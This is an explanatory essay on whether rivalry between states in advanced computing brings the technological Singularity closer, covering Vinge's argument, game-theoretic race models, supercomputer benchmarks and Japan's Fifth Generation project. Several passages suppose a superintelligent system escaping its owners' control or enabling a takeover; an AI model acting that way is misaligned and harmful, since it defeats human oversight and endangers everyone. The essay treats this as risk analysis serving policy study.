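# Competition between major powers in advanced computing and whether it brings the Singularity closer

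## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Since the early 1980s the United States, Japan, several European states and China have competed to build the most advanced computers. They began with national projects in artificial intelligence, moved on to faster supercomputers, and now compete over AI chips and the data centres that house them. Some writers expect this competition to bring forward the technological Singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people drive progress, making it far faster and harder to predict.

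Companies also compete, often for the same chips. Google and OpenAI would remain rivals even if every government lost interest in AI, so evidence that competition in general speeds up AI doesn't show that competition between states does.

### The Singularity

This use of "singularity" goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of electronic computing who also chaired a US committee on intercontinental missiles. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technical change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. The remark does not concern intelligent machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly.

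The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, considered the case in which America and Russia build the first two such machines. He expected no conflict, because the machines would presumably link up into one. His guess for the date was 1978. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he saw an earlier date as desirable.

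Good's mechanism is now called an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round is faster or larger than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set it out in three steps in *The Singularity*. People will build human-level AI, they or that AI will extend it to AI more intelligent than any person, and that AI will lead to superintelligence, which exceeds people as far as people exceed mice. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", which are wars and other disasters, unwillingness, or active prevention. Speed may create a second loop. If computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and computers take over that work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months, so the total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, never exceeds four years. Physical limits would stop the process short of infinity,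 though perhaps far above human ability.

An intelligence explosion depends largely on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10 per cent gain instead yields 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the gains compound to about 21 per cent and there is no explosion. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis lack support and that Chalmers's defence does not fix this. A reader who agrees with Thorstad can still ask whether rivalry hastens transformative AI, meaning AI that affects society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI does not require an intelligence explosion and is easier to reason about.

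The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave "Singularity" its present sense in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that people outpaced natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads, and that machines that did this much faster would open a comparable gap. He named four ways to get there: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on better computer hardware, which is why competition in computing could affect when the Singularity happens.

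### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge asked whether anyone could prevent the Singularity, and answered that if it can happen, it will. His reasoning has four steps.

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage over competitors, be it economic, military or even artistic.
2. The advantage is so attractive that somebody will pursue each advance, even one that governments fear.
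3. A government that forbids an advance therefore only ensures that somebody else gets it first.
4. So bans fail, and automation continues until it produces machines more intelligent than people, if such machines are possible.

Chalmers heard the same reasoning from cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that the US government would not try to block such machines, since this would only raise the chance that a foreign power built them first. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to a Singularity were what he calls motivational defeaters, cases in which people could build the machines but choose not to. If Vinge is right, competition removes a serious obstacle of this kind.

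The argument depends most on step 3, which requires a rival that is capable of the forbidden advance and that no ban restrains. Vinge considered a world in which every government is afraid, but he asserted with little explanation that joint restraint would fail there. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that inspectors would have to be extraordinarily intrusive, because AI research, as they saw it, needs only skilled people and computers, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment. A state that cheated successfully might also end up too strong to punish. The point about inspection is somewhat weaker now than in 2011, because the largest AI systems depend on enormous data centres. The research group Epoch AI tracks 96 of these from outside, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

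Even if all four steps hold, they don't establish when the machines will arrive, which could be in 2030 or 2230. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, but he based those dates on the trend in computer hardware, not on competition. The "somebody else" in step 3 could also be a company rather than a state. Vinge argues that competition of any kind makes the Singularity inevitable, but people often cite his argument as though it showed that competition between states makes the Singularity come early.

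The claim about speed has a separate origin. In a chronology of ideas about AI risk, Muehlhauser traces the idea that a military arms race could hasten a machine takeover to Dennis Feltham Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*. Shulman and Armstrong developed a similar idea into an argument. Because an intelligence explosion multiplies the rate of progress, a state that entered one a few months ahead could soon be many generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm a nuclear rival safely. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. A state that expected even a small fraction of such a lead to be decisive would have strong reason to push research hard. It would also have reason to take risks, since the winner keeps the gains while everyone shares the danger of an accident. The argument covers only incentives, and whether states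 perceive them and whether extra effort saves much time are empirical questions.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), some people believe that the first country to build AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) could dominate the world, and this belief is enough to start a contest even if it is false. The paper adds that the feedback loop may already be in its early stages, with AI systems doing much of the engineering of new AI.

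In a 2005 talk, Vinge described a different link between arms races and the Singularity. He distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He listed the climax of a military arms race as one possible cause of a hard takeoff, along with an innocent experiment and a marketing coup. This link concerns how abrupt the change would be once it began. A race could produce a sudden Singularity late in the century or a gradual one much sooner, so we can learn little about the timing from evidence about the abruptness.

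### Measuring computing power

Claims about who is ahead usually rest on counts of arithmetic operations. One exaflop is a speed of a billion billion operations per second, and a teraflop is a millionth of that. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model, so it depends on both speed and time. A machine that sustains one exaflop for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a slower machine can reach the same total by running for longer.

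Neither number means much unless the precision of the arithmetic is also given. Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of bits, or binary digits. With 64 bits they keep about sixteen decimal digits, with 16 bits three or four, and with 4 bits they can distinguish only sixteen values. Rounding errors can build up over the long calculations in physics or climate simulations, and *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025) notes that these simulations need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data. Machine learning works with 32 bits and increasingly with far fewer.

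An AI accelerator is a chip built for the low-precision arithmetic that training and running AI models require. The Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic and 34 in 64-bit, according to *SGEMM-cube* (2025). A million H100s therefore total 989 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic but only 34 in 64-bit. For Nvidia's later B200, *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports 44.8 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic and about 7,700 in 4-bit. Nvidia cut the 64-bit speed further, to about 1.2 teraflops, on the B300, as *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) points out. Scientists can still use such chips by combining many low-precision operations to imitate a high-precision one, but no comparable technique makes an older scientific machine good at AI work.

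The TOP500 ranks the fastest supercomputers twice a year using a 64-bit test. China's LineShine currently leads with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of the American El Capitan with 1.809. The order reverses on a companion test that allows lower precision, where TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports 7.92 exaflops for LineShine and 16.7 for El Capitan. LineShine gains so little from lower precision mainly because it runs entirely on general processors without accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

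Confusing the two measures can produce absurd results. In Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026), a Chinese official puts the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,592 exaflops. The 500 machines on the November 2026 list total 19.57 exaflops, but the list uses a 64-bit test, and the newspaper notes that the official figure uses a different measure. Comparing the two directly would imply that China has more than 130 times the computing power of all the ranked supercomputers combined, including its own. Epoch AI avoids some of this confusion by counting AI capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work.

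The claim also depends on how far computing power governs progress in AI. In 2010 Chalmers thought software was the larger bottleneck and distrusted forecasts based on hardware. Since then, performance has steadily improved as deep learning has used more data and computing power, as Rendall and colleagues describe. This strengthens the case that a contest over AI chips could affect the date of the Singularity, but it gives much less support to the same claim about a contest over the TOP500.

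### Arms races and space races

People call the contest over AI a race, a word that covers at least two kinds of rivalry. In an arms race, each side fears military inferiority. If one side arms, the other must keep pace to preserve its relative power, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) finds significant analogies between this pattern and a race to superintelligence. Neither side in an arms race can safely stop at any point. The space race of the 1960s was largely about prestige, and it had a finish line that the public could see. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969 and stopped sending them after 1972.

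A race for prestige and a race driven by fear of inferiority can affect timing differently. A prestige race concentrates money on a chosen target and brings that target forward, possibly at the expense of everything else, and the funding can end once somebody wins. The race for first place on the TOP500 looks like this. A race driven by fear is less focused and may last for decades. Uncertainty also strengthens the fear, and AI creates a lot of uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues observe that, unlike planes or missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", so two governments may look at the same facts and both conclude that they are behind.

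Competition in AI is a race in the strict sense only if each side sets its pace mainly by fear of the other getting ahead. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) identifies fear of inferiority as an essential motive for AI research in China, the United States and Europe. But a government may also fund AI because it wants economic growth or better hospitals, and would then spend the same money without a rival. A large budget therefore doesn't show which motive is behind it.

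### How rivalry could change the date

Competition between major powers could most obviously bring the Singularity closer by increasing spending. A government that fears its rival may pay for research and data centres, or make it easier for companies to build them. The extra money helps only to the extent that it adds research or computing capacity that would not otherwise exist. If a state finances a data centre that a company would have built anyway, the date does not move, and if chips are scarce, the state may just outbid another user. ITPro reports such scarcity, with AI companies buying up so much memory and other hardware that operators of scientific supercomputers struggle to get it.

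Rivalry can also weaken restraints on AI development. Vinge argued in 1993 that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how officials and industry leaders, especially in the United States, cite competition with other nations as a reason not to regulate AI. This effect is hard to assess because companies also have commercial reasons to oppose regulation and would presumably find other arguments if China had no AI industry.

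States that fear falling behind also have strong reason to study and steal one another's methods. The Soviet bomb of 1949 owed a good deal to espionage, as Shulman and Armstrong recall. By itself, copying brings the follower closer to the leader without changing when the leader would reach the Singularity. It brings the Singularity closer only if the follower then contributes something new, or if the leader notices the narrowing gap and works faster.

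Rivalry may also delay the Singularity. Secrecy keeps researchers from building on one another's results, and two closed national programmes may each spend years solving the same problem. States deny each other chips through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or computing services to another country. These controls may slow the target country without slowing the leader, or push the target country to build its own chip industry. A state that cannot keep up may also try to sabotage its rival, a danger that *The Manhattan Trap* treats as a familiar cause of conflict in arms races.

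War could count as evidence for or against the claim. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how fighting has cut the development time of battlefield AI from years to months, and argues that such wars feed the arms race between great powers. But battlefield systems are narrow, and a faster drone programme need not bring general AI closer. A large war between the leading powers could destroy chip factories and data centres, and Chalmers counts nuclear war among the events that might set technology back enormously.

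Because rivalry has effects in both directions, finding one of them does not settle whether it accelerates AI overall. If transformative AI arrives in year T₁, and would have arrived in year T₀ in the same world without rivalry between states, the acceleration is T₀ − T₁. A positive number means that rivalry brought the date forward, and a negative one means that secrecy, waste and conflict delayed AI by more than the extra money sped it up. Nobody will ever observe T₀, because it is a counterfactual, and its value depends on how the world without rivalry is described. That world keeps its companies and their commercial rivalry, but its governments might either ignore one another or cooperate. If they would have agreed to hold AI back until safety work caught up, rivalry could bring the date forward a great deal just by preventing that agreement, even if it added no chips.

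Each kind of evidence covers only part of this difference. Formal models show the conditions under which fear of a rival makes a state go faster, but not whether those conditions hold. Past computing races show what governments bought when they felt threatened and what became of it, though each race happened only once and can't be compared with a version without a rival. Econometric studies come closest to estimating a counterfactual, but mostly for technologies other than AI. Counts of chips and data centres show who is building, but not why. Export controls are something like an experiment because they began on known dates and affected some countries more than others, but they test only one way rivalry could affect progress. Statements by officials and executives are evidence of motive, although a speaker may invoke a rival to win money or escape regulation. Only forecasts give an answer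 in years, and they do so by assuming much of what the other evidence leaves uncertain.

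## What formal models say about racing and speed

Economists have modelled research races since the 1970s, originally to find out whether competition for a patent makes an invention arrive sooner. The simplest models give discovery a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a discovery not yet made will occur. A lone researcher with a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year waits ten years on average. If a rival with the same rate works independently, their combined rate is 20 per cent a year, and the average wait for the first success falls to five years. But if they split a fixed pool of talent, each may have a rate of only 5 per cent, so the combined rate stays at 10 per cent and the average wait at ten years.

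Splitting the pool may help a little if small teams get more done per person. If the hazard rate grows with the square root of staff, each half-sized team has a hazard rate of about 7 per cent, and the average wait falls to seven years. But if both teams try the same ideas in the same order, splitting the pool lengthens the wait.

A new competitor also matters less when there are already many. If ten researchers work independently, each with a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, the first success takes one year on average, and an eleventh researcher shortens that by about a month. A rival state therefore speeds up AI research less if many companies are already competing.

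These sums take each researcher's effort as fixed, but a rival may change how hard everyone works. Glenn Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for all its research up front. With more rivals, each firm is less likely to win and so invests less, but the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are looking for it. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) reworked the model so that firms pay for research only while the race lasts, and found that each firm works harder when it has more rivals. AI developers have both kinds of costs, since they buy data centres up front and pay for staff and electricity as they go.

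In Jennifer Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982), firms can vary their spending over time, but they commit to a plan at the start, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In Christopher Harris and John Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), each competitor watches the other's progress and responds. A competitor that falls far enough behind gives up, because it expects the leader to outspend it whenever it threatens to catch up. The leader can then finish at the pace it would have chosen alone. Harris and Vickers added luck in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap narrows.

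Philippe Aghion and co-authors (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a related pattern among British companies. Innovation, measured by patents, peaked in industries with moderate competition. They argue that firms level with their rivals innovate to escape them, while a firm that is behind has little reason to catch up if fierce competition would then leave it little profit. If states behave the same way, a distant second does little to speed up the leader, and rivalry speeds research most when two states are about level. A state may be slower to give up than a firm, though, because it can't leave the market.

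### Races that can end in disaster

The loser of a patent race loses money, but models of AI races usually add a disaster that would harm every competitor and that developers can make less likely by working more carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of this kind. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

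The danger depends on what the teams know. Suppose two teams have µ = 2 and e = 1, so each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster.

- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. Cutting corners would raise a team's chance of winning slightly, but would put at risk the half of cases in which it would have won anyway.
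- If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble, and the risk is 33 per cent.
- If all capabilities are public, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows. It takes large risks when the other team is close, and the overall risk is 42 per cent.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams that know nothing, it rises from zero to 60 per cent. In the model, a team that skimps on safety gets ahead of its rivals, but the equations don't show when it finishes or when it would have finished without them.

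*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck can let the state with the lower score win. A "decisiveness" parameter, m, sets how much a small lead matters. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 99 per cent when m is 50. Risk generally rises with m, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. In one plotted case, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. When m is lower, discovering that the race is lopsided reduces risk more than discovering that it is close increases it.

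Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and by 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built quickly, and in 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, showed that the Soviet Union really was slightly ahead in satellites. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, began treating the delayed American satellite project as urgent, and the first American satellite was launched four months after Sputnik.

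In both cases, fear of a rival seems to have sped up development. But the paper uses one historical case for each combination of gap size (small or large) and information (public or private), so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Missiles and satellites were also engineering projects based on known science, which a government can speed up more easily than a discovery.

Hostility also affects how a lagging state behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up.

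The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does include an arrival date. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms also increases total speed, because the firms move resources from safety to speed. This qualifies the example of the two researchers who share a pool of talent. Splitting the pool can save time, but only if some of the people in it were working on safety.

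Uncertainty gives investors a reason to wait, so standard theory predicts delay when a technology is as unpredictable as AGI. But Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are accelerating their investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this as a preemption game, in which each side moves early so that the other cannot move first. The simpler explanation that investors expect large profits soon also fits.

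### When rivals can hold back together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when competitors would choose pacing without a regulator to make them. Pacing means deliberately limiting the growth of AI capability to a speed that safety work can match. The heads of several AI companies endorsed the idea in 2026. The state of the game at any moment consists of two firms' capabilities, A₁ and A₂, and a safety threshold, X. The threshold represents progress in safety research or in society's preparations, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Each firm chooses how fast to increase its capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time.

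There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once the leader exceeds it, disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ, which may grow as the leader's capability gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because capability already above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at a rate of e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ). Its own progress, Aᵢ, raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress, Aⱼ, lowers them at rate β. Since α is greater than β, equal progress raises both firms' profits. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at rate r.

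Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position. A firm that is behind races to catch up. A firm that is ahead may race to a chosen distance beyond the threshold, and then waits for its rival or for safety. When the firms are level, they race below the threshold, move at speed g once they reach it, and pause if they are a little above it. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety.

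The comparison is easy to work out if the hazard rate is the same at every distance above the threshold. Suppose that the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) and they face no danger, so the future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times current profits. If both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β but might end at any moment, and the future is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

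λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard rate is 5 per cent or more per unit of time. If r is 0.25, pacing is worth 5 times current profits at any hazard rate. Racing is worth about 5.6 times current profits if the hazard rate is 3 per cent, and 4 times if it is 10 per cent.

Another condition determines whether racing can last. Against a rival that always races, a firm prefers to race too as long as λ is no higher than (1 − g)α. If α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, that limit is 15 per cent, and there are three regions:

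| Hazard rate per unit of time | Can both firms racing be an equilibrium? | Can both firms pacing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 per cent | Yes | No |
| 5 to 15 per cent | Yes | Yes |
| Above 15 per cent | No | Yes |

Below 5 per cent, both firms race because they prefer to, so there is no failure of cooperation to fix. Between 5 and 15 per cent, both would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain.

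Hidden capabilities make joint pacing harder to sustain. Suppose firms deploy each new model only after a lag L, and rivals can't see the model until then. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. In the example above, joint pacing survives a lag of up to about 3.1 units of time when the hazard rate is 10 per cent, but only about 0.5 when it is 6 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a firm's internal models could shorten the lag.

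Openness therefore has opposite effects in different models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other later, so a firm that can see its rival can make its restraint depend on what the rival does.

An earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, technology ends up somewhere between the level where a monopolist would stop and the higher level where a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic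 who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Both papers are about firms, and each suggests only in a footnote that its model may also apply to the United States and China. A state might care only about its position relative to its rival. In the pacing model that would mean α = β, which the assumptions exclude. If it were allowed, equal progress would gain the two states nothing, so any danger at all would make an agreement to pace better for both than racing. They could still end up racing at any hazard rate up to (1 − g)α.

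### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race between states is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The two games differ only in whether a state whose rival holds back would rather race and win or hold back too.

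*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes the prisoner's dilemma for states. Each state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a state that does more of it becomes less secure, so both states do as little as they can. The formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, which the paper treats as a more distant worry than defeat. The race in this model doesn't come from rivalry, because a state's own capability counts just as much when ψ is zero. A state that cared nothing about its rival would neglect safety to the same extent.

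*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, since otherwise there would be little reason to race. But a system that could defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. Whoever ran it could overthrow their own government, and rivals might go to war to stop it from being completed. A state that understood this would not want to build it even if it could do so unopposed.

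In the illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than one chance in nine that its rival will do the same, so verification would not have to be very reliable. But if mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, the state needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. How easy it is to cooperate therefore depends on how much worse racing is than mutual restraint.

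The paper also gives an example in which racing is rational. A government expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the government does not. If the government regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, it builds. So Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on governments believing that the danger is large and that the rival can be persuaded to hold back.

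Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, bring both games into one model. Two states each choose between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they win, and pausing, with none. Their choices depend on the gap between them, on uncertainty σ about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and on the winner's advantage W, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). They also depend on C, the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The result is one of four "strategic worlds":

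- In Preemption, both states race, because they fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. If one state leads by 0.2, the formulas give Subversion when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Someone who thinks losing control could kill everyone would presumably put C well above 1.6, while someone who thinks the worst case is an expensive accident would put it lower.

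Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. None of these measures what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model is also less informative about a moratorium than the paper's title suggests, because when both states pause, one of them still wins and builds superintelligence safely. The model can therefore show when states would accept less risk, but not how much later superintelligence would arrive.

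Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, add detail about time. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two games and includes the returns that states earn before anyone reaches AGI and beliefs about when that will happen. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Root (2026), finds that shared risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

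### Whether the winner gains a decisive advantage

Most of these models assume that winning is worth a great deal. *The Manhattan Trap* names two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI capability must advance so quickly that rivals can't keep up, and superintelligence must be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states could use their own projects to maintain rough parity.

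Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race would gain enough of an advantage to dominate its rivals. A state whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. They also think a large lead would be hard to keep. A rival can steal a finished model, and AI companies are far from able to stop a determined state from doing so. The rival can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, which costs less than developing a more advanced model than any that exists. If these methods fail, it may sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres.

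The best reason to still expect a decisive advantage is Shulman and Armstrong's argument that it could come from an intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control, in which case no state would have the advantage. That risk lowers the expected value of winning, but a government confident in its engineers may discount it.

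Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racing rival 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet with these payoffs, racing is never worse than restraint. It is equally good if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a state that is at all unsure whether its rival will hold back should race.

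The argument for restraint therefore also depends on a premise that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum supply, that a state that holds back makes its rival more likely to do the same. They warn against reading much into the exact payoffs, but these give an idea of how strong the effect would have to be. If the rival has a 20 per cent chance of holding back when the state races, restraint is the better choice only if it raises that chance above about 47 per cent.

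A smaller prize makes restraint easier. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 for two evenly matched states lowers the upper limit of Preemption from about 1.6 to 0.8. Losing control would then need to be only about half as bad to keep the states from racing unconditionally. But the states base their decision on the advantage they expect, whether or not it is real.

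### When a rival changes the pace

A rival can bring AGI forward by making a state spend more or by making it less cautious. The patent-race models cover the first effect, which depends on whether the rival adds resources or only divides existing ones, and on how close the competitors are. Fudenberg and Koh's models cover the second. Firms in these models have a fixed top speed, so a rival can only affect whether they slow down.

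In the pacing model with a constant hazard rate, a lone firm that races instead of pacing gains (1 − g)α in profit growth and accepts the hazard rate λ. It therefore races whenever λ is below (1 − g)α, which is 15 per cent in the example above. Two rivals can end up racing below the same limit. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent, a lone firm would race, while two rivals would either race just as fast or hold each other back. In this model, rivalry never brings AGI forward and may delay it.

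This result comes from the profit formula, in which a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits but doesn't change the percentage by which the firm's own progress raises them. *Racing to Ruin* allows that percentage to rise as the rival advances, and competition can then push technology past the point where a monopolist would stop. The effect of competition therefore depends heavily on whether being behind makes the next step forward more valuable. It plausibly does for a state that fears military defeat, but it may not for one that has no hope of catching up.

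Even then, competition would change AGI's arrival date only in some cases. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms move at the same fixed speed until they stop. If a monopolist would reach AGI before stopping, AGI arrives on the same day with or without a rival. If a monopolist would stop too early but competing firms would continue far enough to reach it, AGI arrives only because of the rival.

It is fair to compare a race with a lone firm if governments would otherwise ignore each other. If they would cooperate, the race should be compared with joint pacing, and racing is then much faster. With g = 0.5, a racing firm on the safety threshold gets as far in five units of time as a pacing firm does in ten.

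Nobody can turn those units into years. A unit could be a month or a decade, and nobody has measured α, β or the hazard rate of a disaster for any real company, let alone a state. When racing and pacing are both equilibria, the mathematics doesn't determine which one will happen. A state also isn't a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration has to win elections every four years, which may give it reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with China. And no model can show what a government would have spent without a rival, because modelers have to assume an answer before they can calculate anything.

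## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Western response, 1981 to 1993

The first contest between states over machine intelligence began in October 1981, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a plan for a new kind of computer at a conference in Tokyo. MITI had guided Japanese industry to success in steel, cars, consumer electronics and memory chips, so Western governments took the plan seriously. By 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community had started their own programmes. Because this contest is over, we can compare each side's fears with the results of its spending.

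### A computer built on logic

MITI called its computer the Fifth Generation because the previous four generations had used, in turn, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips that packed in far more circuits. The new machine would keep those chips, but MITI wanted about a thousand processors to work at the same time, whereas conventional computers carried out instructions one after another. MITI also wanted the machine to draw conclusions from knowledge, which ordinary programs did clumsily.

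The Fifth Generation project used logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by proving the answer from them. Given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's, the computer can prove that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. Each step in a proof is a logical inference, and engineers rated the machines by how many inferences they could make per second. MITI aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion. According to a 1983 American plan cited in Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), existing logic machines could make about 10,000. The designers hoped that with enough rules and speed, a computer could translate languages, understand speech and give expert advice.

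MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in 1982. It began with 50 researchers and had 90 by 1989 (Cusumano, 1989, *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*). The researchers were to spend three years studying existing methods and building first prototypes, four years on small parallel systems, and three years on the full machine. MITI had expected companies to share the cost, but they refused, so the budget was half what MITI had proposed. Eight firms lent researchers at the government's expense, but only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, showed much enthusiasm.

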